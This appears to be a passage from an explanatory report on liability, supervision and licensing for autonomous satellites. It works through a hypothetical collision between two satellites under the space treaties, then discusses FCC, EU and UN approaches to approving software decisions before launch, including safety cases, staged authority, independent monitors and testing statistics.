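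The experts' report is due in the same year as the planned demonstration of Golden Dome's space-based interceptors. The convention works by consensus, so any one member could still keep such weapons out of an agreement.

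## Who answers for damage when software made the decision?

Governments are still arguing over binding rules for autonomous weapons, but two older treaties already determine which states answer for damage satellites cause. Neither treaty distinguishes between decisions made by a person and decisions made by software.

### What the treaties require

Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty (reprinted in United Nations, 2002), each state is responsible for its national activities in space, including those of its private companies. This is unusual, because international law doesn't normally hold a state responsible for what private companies do. The companies also need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

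Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in space. Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" to each other's interests. They must consult beforehand if they have reason to believe a planned activity could cause harmful interference.

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Liability Convention, assigns liability to launching states. A *launching state* is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A satellite can have several launching states, and a victim can claim the whole sum from any of them. That state can then seek a contribution from the others.

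Under Article II, the launching state has to pay for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight even if nobody made a mistake. Lawyers call this *absolute liability*. If a piece of Plover falls through a roof in Chile, Chile only has to show that the piece came from Plover and caused the damage. It doesn't matter whether an engineer or a program chose Plover's last burn. In 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid three million Canadian dollars in a settlement.

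Article III applies to damage to another state's satellite in space. The launching state pays only if the damage was due to its own fault or that of "persons for whom it is responsible". The usual justification is that satellite operators accept some risk of collision, while people on the ground don't. The Convention doesn't define fault. The law firm Taylor Wessing reads the term's history as pointing to negligence, errors of judgement and breaches of a duty of care, all of which are human failings.

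Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes launching states liable without mentioning fault. But between states that have accepted both that treaty and the Liability Convention, the Convention's more specific rule would normally apply.

### Two satellites that kept to their limits

Suppose a Danish company operates Plover and launched it from California. A Canadian company operates another satellite, Heron, which it launched from India.

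At 06:00, Plover detects a conjunction with a dead rocket stage and plans a burn for 10:00. It checks its new path against Heron's published path and finds no danger. At 07:00, it reports the plan to its operator, which publishes Plover's path only once a day and doesn't update it. At 08:00, Heron plans a burn to avoid a different piece of debris. It checks its new path against Plover's published path, which doesn't include the 10:00 burn. Both satellites make their burns, and that afternoon they collide.

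Each satellite kept to its authorisation, but the people who wrote the authorisations, supplied the data or watched the satellites may still have been at fault if they were careless.

| Possible fault | What went wrong | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly set limits | Neither authorisation made the satellite wait until its new path was public | The authorisations and the analysis behind them |
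| Poor data | Heron relied on an outdated path for Plover | Time-stamped copies of the published paths |
| No coordination | The operators had no agreement on who moves and didn't use a shared screening service | Emails, agreements and the service's records |
| Late supervision | Plover's operator had the plan for three hours and did nothing with it | Telemetry, alarm logs and staff rotas |
| Defective model | If a neural network planned Heron's burn, it may have chosen a needlessly risky one | Training and test records, and a replay on a copy of the network |

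Canada has a fairly good case against Plover's side, because Plover's operator had time to announce the burn and submit the new path to SpaceX's free screening service. Denmark could reply that the operator updated its predictions once a day, as NASA recommends, but that defence is weak because NASA also recommends announcing automated burns early enough for screening, though its advice isn't binding. Heron's operator could have used the screening service too, so a tribunal might well find fault on both sides.

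Suppose Heron was worth 30 million euros and Plover 10 million, and the tribunal holds Plover's side 60 per cent responsible. Plover's side would owe 18 million for Heron, and Heron's side would owe 4 million for Plover. The Convention has no explicit formula for dividing losses between the two sides of a collision, so the tribunal would have to rely on Article XII, which refers to "justice and equity". If neither side can prove the other's fault, each bears its own loss.

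The United States is a launching state for Plover because the rocket left from California. Denmark is one only if it "procured" the launch, and lawyers disagree about what that means when a private company buys the launch. Canada could therefore claim the 18 million from the United States, which could try to recover it from Denmark. The United States might object that a Danish company isn't a person for whom it is responsible. Article V makes joint launching states liable together for "any damage caused", which favours Canada, but it leaves open how this fits with the fault requirement in Article III.

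If a fragment destroys a Japanese satellite worth 20 million euros, Japan can claim from both Denmark's and Canada's sides if it proves that either was at fault. The two sides would then share the cost according to their fault, or pay 10 million euros each if nobody can establish the shares. If a fragment damages a house in Chile, both sides are liable even if neither was at fault.

Collecting the money could be slow. Heron's owner can't bring its own claim under the Liability Convention, so Canada has to present one through diplomatic channels, normally within a year. If another year of talks fails, either state can request a three-member claims commission. Including the time allowed for choosing its members and reaching a decision, the process could take about three and a half years. The decision is binding only if both states have agreed to that. Heron's owner could sue in a launching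 state's courts instead, but Canada couldn't then claim for the same damage under the Convention.

Evidence may also be hard to get. The collision destroys any records that Plover hasn't yet sent to Earth, and the Convention doesn't expressly require companies to hand over the rest. After the 2009 collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, neither the United States nor Russia is known to have made a claim under the Convention.

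### Is there a liability gap?

In the Plover case, anyone can read the satellites' rules and see which precaution was missing. Taylor Wessing argues that AI could leave victims without a remedy when its decisions can't be checked this way. If nobody can explain why a neural network chose a burn, the victim can't easily prove that careless design or training caused it. If the behaviour was also unforeseeable, the operator can argue that it took every reasonable precaution.

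Suppose a network on Heron chooses a burn towards Plover even though its data are correct. The developer trained it carefully, and it passed 100,000 simulated encounters without an error. Its failure rate could still be about 1 in 33,000, and at that rate a constellation that manoeuvres as often as Starlink could make six wrong burns in six months without anyone having been obviously negligent.

But Article III already leaves some victims without compensation. If an undetectable crack in a valve had caused Heron to hit Plover, Denmark couldn't have proved fault either. States accepted this when they limited liability in space to cases of fault. Learned software could leave more victims uncompensated by making such accidents more common or harder to explain. For now, large constellations use conventional algorithms, which engineers can examine.

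The National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) warns that a collision between two autonomous systems could leave "no obvious defendant". It says responsibility may be split among a manufacturer, an AI developer, a launch company and an operator in different countries. It also assumes that people can't easily update or override a satellite after launch, which isn't true of most of the spacecraft described so far.

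In *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a working group of the International Institute of Space Law points out that a victim can always identify at least one launching state to claim against under the Convention, most easily the one that registered the satellite. Canada can therefore make a claim without first working out which of Plover's suppliers wrote the faulty code. The group, whose findings aren't a formal position of the institute, also suggests that fault may lie in how people programmed, tested or deployed the software.

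Knowing whom to claim against doesn't prove fault, however, and the working group accepts that AI makes fault harder to prove. If a Japanese firm trained Plover's software, Denmark might argue that the firm isn't a person for whom it is responsible. Canada would then have to show that the Danish operator should have found the defect. Members of the International Institute of Space Law disagree about which state is responsible under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. One would allow the developer's state to be held responsible, since it may be the only state able to supervise software updates. Others place responsibility on the state that deploys and controls the satellite.

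A sale in orbit causes a similar problem. If the Danish company sells Plover to a Brazilian one, the original launching states remain liable, but the new owner sets the limits. The working group recommends that liability pass to the new operator, which is in the best position to manage the risk. The buyer and seller can agree to this by contract, but their contract can't take away Canada's rights against the launching states.

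Graham, Thangavel and Martin (2023), in *New Challenges for International Space Law*, consider whether software could count as a space object. If it did, a state that procured only the AI might become a launching state. So far, there is more support for the narrower view that a space object must be physical.

They also report a proposal to look for fault in the decision to delegate. Launching states would have to authorise and supervise all "intelligent" space objects and take diligent steps to prevent damage. The best argument for this is that an operator can foresee that some burns will be wrong, even if it can't foresee which. A careful operator would therefore limit each burn, announce it in advance and install an independent monitor. If Heron's operator did none of this, Denmark could prove human fault from the authorisation, without explaining the network's choice.

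Taken too far, this reasoning would make every delegation a fault. The operator would then pay for any accident its software caused, but Article III doesn't impose absolute liability. Delegating can be the careful choice. If a stuck valve sent Plover into Heron while the software waited for approval to close it, the fault might lie in having required approval.

A narrower test is whether a careful operator would have delegated the decision with the same limits and evidence. This avoids much of the difficulty, fits the Convention's wording, and leaves victims uncompensated only when everyone took reasonable care. It also gives operators a reason to keep good records, though a state whose operator kept none might still escape liability because the claimant has to prove fault.

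No authority has clearly adopted this test. In 2023, Graham and colleagues found no settled case law on liability for AI in space. Tricco, Almenar and colleagues ask what fault means for AI in *The protection of AI-based space systems from a data-driven governance perspective*, but don't answer the question. Graham and colleagues suggest an additional protocol to define fault, but it would bind only the states that ratified it. Until one is in force, companies are likely to keep dividing much of the risk among themselves through contracts and insurance.

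### Does supervision require a command link?

AstroForge's plan to fly a satellite that can't receive commands raises the question of what "continuing supervision" means. If telemetry shows that the satellite's burns have become dangerous, a regulator can order the company to stop them, but the company can't comply. On one reading of Article VI, the regulator would then be observing the satellite rather than supervising it. The "control" that Article VIII gives the registering state would also seem to have little practical effect.

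The text also supports a more permissive reading. Article VI requires the state to supervise a company's activities, and regulators normally do this by setting conditions, reading reports and enforcing licences, not by flying the satellites. Article VIII covers dead satellites, which no longer respond to commands, and nearly every working spacecraft is out of contact some of the time, so "control" there probably means legal authority rather than a working radio link.

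However, a dead satellite had a link and lost it after launch, whereas AstroForge would deliberately launch without one. Any state supervision that could change the satellite's behaviour would have to happen before launch. That might be enough for a satellite that has little propellant and whose permission to manoeuvre ends after 30 days, but it would be much harder to defend for one with five years of propellant.

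The permissive reading seems more consistent with the treaty as a whole, but the treaty doesn't define continuing supervision. No international court or claims commission appears to have ruled on whether such supervision requires a command link.

### The duty to switch off a transmitter

A narrower rule may require spacecraft to carry a receiver, however "supervision" is interpreted. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, maintains the Radio Regulations, a treaty on radio frequency use. Rule No. 22.1, in ITU's *Article 22 Space services*, requires space stations to have "devices to ensure immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" whenever the regulations require such cessation. A space station here is any radio station in space, including one on an uncrewed satellite, and telecommand means a command sent by radio.

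That text comes from an older edition. According to ITU (2024), the current edition took effect on 1 January 2025, so any company relying on the rule should check the wording in that edition.

The rule exists to stop interference. IARU (2019), the international union of amateur radio societies, explains that affected operators want the transmitter responsible switched off quickly. Some satellite designers have apparently neglected the requirement. ITU's *Cessation of emissions* (2003), a letter to governments, warned that it might not be "systematically incorporated" in satellites and reminded all users that it was an obligation.

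American law has been more flexible. As it stood in early 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cessation of emissions* (section 25.207 of the FCC's rules) required satellites to have a sure way to stop transmitting, and accepted "battery life, timing devices, ground command, etc." For amateur satellites, the Code's *Space station* specifically requires that the transmitter can be shut off by telecommand whenever the FCC orders it.

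The commercial rule may have changed. DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026) reports that the FCC adopted an order on 22 July 2026 replacing its Part 25 satellite rules with a new Part 100. The FCC says the new part revises many of the old rules "from first principles", so a company launching in 2027 can't assume that the choice of a timer will remain.

Under the older texts, a satellite with a timer and no receiver could satisfy the FCC and still breach No. 22.1. An FCC licence wouldn't excuse the breach, because the Radio Regulations also bind the United States. If a faulty transmitter drowns out another satellite's signals, a ground command could switch it off at the next contact, perhaps within hours, but a timer set to expire after a year could let the interference continue for months.

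AstroForge could avoid the conflict by fitting a small receiver that can only switch off the transmitter. The satellite would still choose its own path, and an attacker who gained access to the receiver couldn't steer the satellite.

But neither rule covers thrusters. A satellite built this way could stop transmitting when ordered to but keep firing its thrusters, and its operator would no longer receive telemetry.

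## How could regulators approve autonomous decisions before launch?

It may be impossible to stop a satellite that keeps firing its thrusters after it stops transmitting, so regulators have to address that risk before launch. They already examine a satellite's radio frequencies and its plan for limiting debris, but they ask much less about which decisions its software is allowed to make.

### What the FCC asks

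Commercial satellites in the United States need a licence from the FCC because they use radio. In July 2026, the FCC adopted its new Part 100 rules in the order *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026). Applicants now mostly certify on standard forms that their systems meet the rules, instead of writing the long technical explanations the old process often required. If an applicant can certify everything, FCC staff presume that granting the licence is in the public interest, an approach the commission calls "default to yes". Staff look more closely at seven categories of application, such as those that request a waiver or involve foreign ownership. Autonomous decision-making isn't one of the seven, though it may still come up when staff review a debris plan.

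Operators must also share their satellites' predicted paths with approved tracking services and file periodic safety reports, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adopts Landscape-Shifting Space Licensing Overhaul*. These rules help other operators avoid a satellite, but they don't limit what its software may decide. Most licences now last 20 years by default, and an operator may replace the software many times in that time.

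The FCC applied its light approach on 25 November 2026, when it allowed SpaceX to launch Starmind, a constellation of up to a million satellites that will serve as data centres in orbit. SpaceX committed to release the satellites at a low altitude and check that they work before raising them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). A satellite that fails the check will fall back into the atmosphere sooner than it would from a higher orbit. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for altitudes below 600 kilometres. To go higher, SpaceX must submit a final plan and apply to modify its licence, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026).

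SpaceX intends to communicate with the satellites mainly by laser. The approval covers backup radio links, including some for emergency commands, according to TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world*. SpaceX must also report close approaches twice a year, as it does for Starlink, according to Head Topics' *FCC Approves SpaceX OneWeb 1M Satellite Constellation With Waiver Delay*. This condition is less certain than the others because the article's headline wrongly names OneWeb.

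None of these reported conditions specifies which manoeuvres the software may make without approval. A second-generation Starlink satellite makes an avoidance burn about every eight days. At that rate, a million satellites would make 125,000 burns a day, or about three every two seconds. People couldn't approve each one individually, so the constellation will depend on limits that SpaceX sets for itself.

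### What Europe asks

The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025 to replace differing national rules with common requirements on safety, resilience and sustainability. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*, the European Parliament's industry committee backed it on 19 November 2026 by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and supported opening negotiations with the member states. The act is therefore still a proposal.

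The committee's main changes concern cost, speed and competition. One would treat some applications as approved if the authority didn't decide in time, as WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026) explains. The regulator would then be on the loop, since permission would take effect unless it objected. That may be harmless for a routine satellite, but an overworked authority could approve a new kind of autonomous control without examining it. The committee allows exceptions, and new kinds of autonomous control would be a sensible one.

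Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, including by overriding or stopping it. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so Article 14 doesn't require approval of each decision. But it probably doesn't apply to most spacecraft. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products listed in the act or has one of the listed uses, and neither list includes spacecraft. A satellite network that carries public communications may be an exception. It might count as "critical digital infrastructure", and AI that protects it from collisions might then be high-risk.

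Even for such a network, the AI Act wouldn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it may not apply to much of today's automatic collision avoidance. It also exempts systems used only for military purposes or developed only for scientific research.

France's technical regulation on space operations, issued in 2011 and revised in 2024, requires operators to be able to receive information about a spacecraft's condition and send it commands throughout the operation. The French space agency, CNES, checks compliance before the government grants a licence. A satellite without a receiver, such as AstroForge's Autonomy-1, would have difficulty meeting this requirement. The rule preserves people's ability to intervene but does not specify what software may do on its own, so a satellite with a receiver could still make every decision itself.

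### What the proposals would add

UNOOSA recommends that states consider adopting an international code of practice for AI in space. The code would require decisions to be explainable and traceable in proportion to their risk, and critical functions to be guaranteed to fail safely. UNOOSA also wants states to promote reports after incidents and safety cases before deployment. A *safety case* is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

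UNOOSA doesn't specify who would check any of this. The table gives plausible answers for its proposals and three others.

| Proposal | Who could check it | Cost to the operator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The licensing authority, with outside engineers | Months of analysis for a new design, less for copies | The operator argues for a conclusion it has already assumed |
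| Fail-safe behaviour | Inspectors who watch tests on a replica | Extra hardware and some interrupted work | The fallback is unsafe in some phases of the mission |
| Incident reports | The authority, which compares reports across companies | Days of work per incident, and some embarrassment | Operators keep near misses to themselves |
| Regular reviews | A national authority or a UN body | Small for a review of rules, larger for a review of each spacecraft | A fault appears just after a review |
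| Registered statement of what the system may decide | The state that registers the spacecraft | A few pages, kept up to date | The statement is vague or helps an adversary |
| Common evidence before launch and after communication gaps | The authority, by checking samples | A standard set of tests and automatic record-keeping | Routine reports bury the important ones |

In a safety case, the operator might claim that Plover's avoidance software doesn't endanger other satellites. It could argue that the monitor blocks burns outside the envelope, that other operators learn of each burn in time, and that the valves close if a thruster malfunctions. It would support each point with tests or analysis. A reviewer can then look for weak points, such as a monitor that relies on the same position estimate as the software it checks. A certificate stating only that Plover complies with the rules wouldn't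 reveal that weakness.

But a safety case can become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was already safe. A regulator can reduce this risk by paying independent engineers to look for reasons a spacecraft might be unsafe.

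Incident reports work best if every operator has to file them. If only one company reports its near misses, it will look more dangerous than competitors that say nothing. In aviation, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, so that pilots and controllers can describe mistakes without exposing themselves to blame. A similar system for satellites could publish the lessons without naming the company.

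A registered statement would build on the Registration Convention of 1975, which requires states to give the United Nations a spacecraft's basic orbit, launch date and general function. States could also report that Plover may change its altitude by up to 10 kilometres without approval, how much notice it gives, when its permission ends and whom to call. Other operators would then know that Plover might move by itself. The limit of two burns a week should stay in a confidential part of the statement, since an adversary could exploit it.

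Under the common evidence requirement, every operator would run the same test encounters before launch, so that a regulator could compare systems. Some of the encounters should be secret, so that developers can't train their software to pass them. After each communication gap, the spacecraft would send a report showing that it had kept to its authorisation. This could be excessive for Plover, which has ten gaps a day and would produce 3,650 reports a year. Ten thousand such satellites would produce more than 36 million. It makes more sense to require a report only when a gap lasts longer than planned or the spacecraft has used its delegated authority.

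### The United Nations space committee

An international code would probably go through the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which has more than 100 member states and decides by consensus. The International Institute of Space Law (IISL) working group wants AI on the committee's agenda. Its report discusses a UN resolution, a new UN working group on AI, and AI guidelines within an international code of conduct for space. Governments never adopted that code of conduct, because talks on it broke down in 2015.

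The group presented its findings to the committee's legal subcommittee in May 2025 and submitted a paper to the full committee in June, according to IISL. Such a paper informs delegates but doesn't commit them to anything. COPUOS doesn't appear to have adopted a code, resolution or guidelines on AI in 2026. The committee took about nine years to agree on its voluntary guidelines on the sustainability of space activities, which it adopted in 2019.

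The working group reportedly also proposed reviews every 12 to 24 months. That would be unusually frequent for international guidelines, but it may be too slow for an individual spacecraft, since Starlink satellites make more than 400,000 avoidance burns in a year. An incident, a major software update or a sale to a new owner should therefore also trigger a review.

### How much can testing prove?

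Suppose an operator wants to show that its software fails less than once in 10,000 decisions. If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, then

chance of no failures in *n* trials = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Software with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. An operator whose software completes 30,000 representative trials without a failure can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is lower than 1 in 10,000. If the software fails once during the trials, the operator needs about 47,000 trials in total to make the same claim.

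Plover may make at most two burns a week, so 30,000 burns would take at least 288 years. Starlink satellites make that many in about 26 days. But even a proven failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could be too high for Starmind, whose satellites might then fail to make a safe burn about a dozen times a day. Few missed burns would end in a collision, but a burn towards another satellite could be much worse.

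Simulation is faster. One computer can run 30,000 encounters of ten seconds each in three and a half days, including combinations of faults that nobody would risk in orbit. But the trials also have to be representative. If the simulation leaves out a sensor fault that occurs in one real encounter in 1,000 and always makes the software fail, the software could pass a million simulated encounters despite a true failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000. This kind of omission occurred with InnoCube's reaction wheels.

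Shadow mode can reveal faults that the simulation left out, but as with AstroForge's Solo, it never tests how the software handles the results of its own decisions.

*Staged authority* fills some of that gap. The operator gives the software limited authority at first and more as evidence accumulates. Suppose Plover's company flies 100 copies of the satellite, and each faces 40 encounters a year that call for a burn. The regulator might set these stages.

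| Stage | What the satellites may do | Decisions without failure before the next stage | Failure rate this supports, with 95 per cent confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Plan burns that engineers compare with their own | 300 | Below 1 in 100 | 4 weeks |
| Veto | Make burns after giving engineers eight hours' notice | 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 9 months |
| Limited authority | Make small burns without waiting, away from crewed spacecraft | 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 7½ years |

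The regulator accepts weaker evidence in the early stages because a failure can do less harm then. If the software fails, the satellites should go back a stage while engineers investigate.

Regulators could approve the software's authority in stages, as the FCC has done with the size of a constellation. In January 2026, the FCC approved another 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites but deferred the rest of SpaceX's request, partly because the satellites were largely unproven in orbit, according to Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites, SpaceX Given Deployment Deadlines*. The FCC order set the total at 15,000.

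Deployment deadlines can give operators a reason to expand before there is enough evidence that their software works. The Starmind authorisation becomes invalid if SpaceX doesn't have half a million satellites operating by November 2038, according to IBTimes UK. A regulator that holds back a constellation until that evidence exists should also extend the deadline.

An independent monitor reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose 300 trials show that a neural network proposes a dangerous burn less than once in 100 decisions. Engineers then feed the monitor 300 dangerous commands of the kinds the network might produce, and it blocks them all, so it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. If the network and the monitor fail independently, a dangerous burn gets through less than once in 10,000 decisions, and the operator needs 600 trials instead of 30,000 to show this. The confidence is slightly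 lower, at about 90 per cent, because both claims have to be true.

The reduction in trials depends heavily on the network and the monitor failing independently. If 5 per cent of the network's failures come from a bad sensor that also misleads the monitor, the combined failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,700. A regulator could reasonably ask for the monitor to have a separate sensor before accepting fewer trials.

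### When does an updated model need fresh approval?

The limited-authority stage would take seven and a half years, and no company is likely to leave its software unchanged for that long. Strictly speaking, every retrained network is a new system with no record, so the count should start again. Operators might put off useful corrections if regulators insisted on this, but if regulators ignored updates, an operator could get approval for one network and then fly another.

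The FCC already deals with a similar problem when it decides which changes to a licensed satellite need approval. Under the FCC order, an American operator can add another company's radio station to its satellite by notifying the commission 30 days ahead, if it certifies that its debris plan and operating limits will stay the same. Otherwise, it has to apply for a major modification. The commission is also asking whether it could shorten its list of major modifications, so the trend is towards fewer approvals.

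For software, a regulator could base the distinction on what an update can affect.

| Change | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|
| Retrained network with the same job, limits and monitor | Operator repeats the standard tests, runs the network in shadow mode and notifies the regulator |
| Wider limits, a new kind of manoeuvre or less notice to other operators | Fresh approval |
| A new monitor or fallback, or a sensor that either relies on | Fresh approval, because the rest of the safety case depends on it |
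| Urgent repair of a dangerous fault | Immediate installation with reduced authority, and review afterwards |

The case for a light check is much weaker without an independent monitor. The spacecraft's safety then depends on the network itself, and retraining could change how the network behaves in any situation.

Average test results can also hide new faults. Suppose the old network fails 20 of 10,000 test encounters and the new one fails 10. If the old network handled eight of those ten correctly, the update has fixed 18 problems and introduced eight. Engineers should examine those eight failures before installing the update, particularly if the failures are similar. They should also keep the old version on board so that the satellite can return to it. UNOOSA recommends that companies prepare such roll-back procedures.

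Regulators could make approval faster by adopting a method used for medical devices. In the United States, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the Food and Drug Administration approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a developer specifies in advance. A satellite operator could ask for the same kind of authorisation in advance for updates.

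Even a small update needs a check of how it is installed, as the loss of Mars Global Surveyor showed.

### Objections

National regulators can make rules faster than international bodies can. This matters because companies worry that rules will be out of date by the time they take effect, as international ones may well be. The FCC, for example, proposed its Part 100 rules in October 2025 and adopted them nine months later. It could also add a few questions to its existing forms, asking applicants to certify that their satellite has an independent monitor, announces its burns, can receive a stop command, and carries a permission with an expiry date. This would add almost no time to routine applications, and staff would look closely only at applicants who couldn't certify all four.

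The FCC's staff specialise in radio, but the new rules include a general framework for letting other expert agencies handle part of a review. The Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce could be a candidate. Mondaq's *Ground Control To Major Reform* (2026) reports that the office has asked which companies would be interested in having it certify novel space activities.

Operators may also object that a detailed review would expose trade secrets. A regulator can examine confidential material without publishing it, and doesn't need to see everything. If an independent monitor keeps the satellite within its limits, the regulator needs to understand the monitor thoroughly but the neural network much less. The network's weights can remain secret, but the limits that affect other operators have to be public. A company that relies on the network alone to keep its satellite within those limits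 should have to show the regulator more.

A strict country may lose business to a lenient one. Operators can register a company abroad, get a licence there and still sell services in the stricter country. The stricter country can respond by requiring operators to meet its own safety requirements before they can sell there. In 2024, the FCC would still accept a foreign operator's debris plan if the operator showed that its home authority provided "direct and effective regulatory oversight", according to Mondaq's *FCC Doubles Down On 'Case-by-Case' Approach To Orbital Debris Mitigation Plan Review*. That can avoid duplicate work, but the test's reliability depends on how well the FCC knows the foreign authority.

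The European Parliament's committee wants decisions that recognise foreign rules as equivalent to expire after four years, with a single one-year extension allowed. WH Partners adds that recognition would depend on whether the other country opens its market to European operators. The time limit would help the EU notice when foreign rules weaken. The market condition has little to do with safety, and could exclude satellites from a country with good rules because of a trade dispute. Neither measure would affect an operator that sells nothing in Europe but has satellites in the same orbits.

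Military satellites are harder to include. The FCC doesn't license satellites owned by the Defense Department, though companies that provide commercial services to the armed forces do need a licence, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover unarmed satellites, so a military satellite that dodges debris by itself may not go through either review. The armed forces could have engineers from outside the programme examine its safety case in secret. They would still have to decide how much to tell other operators, who at least need to know whether the satellite may move without warning and whom to call if it does.
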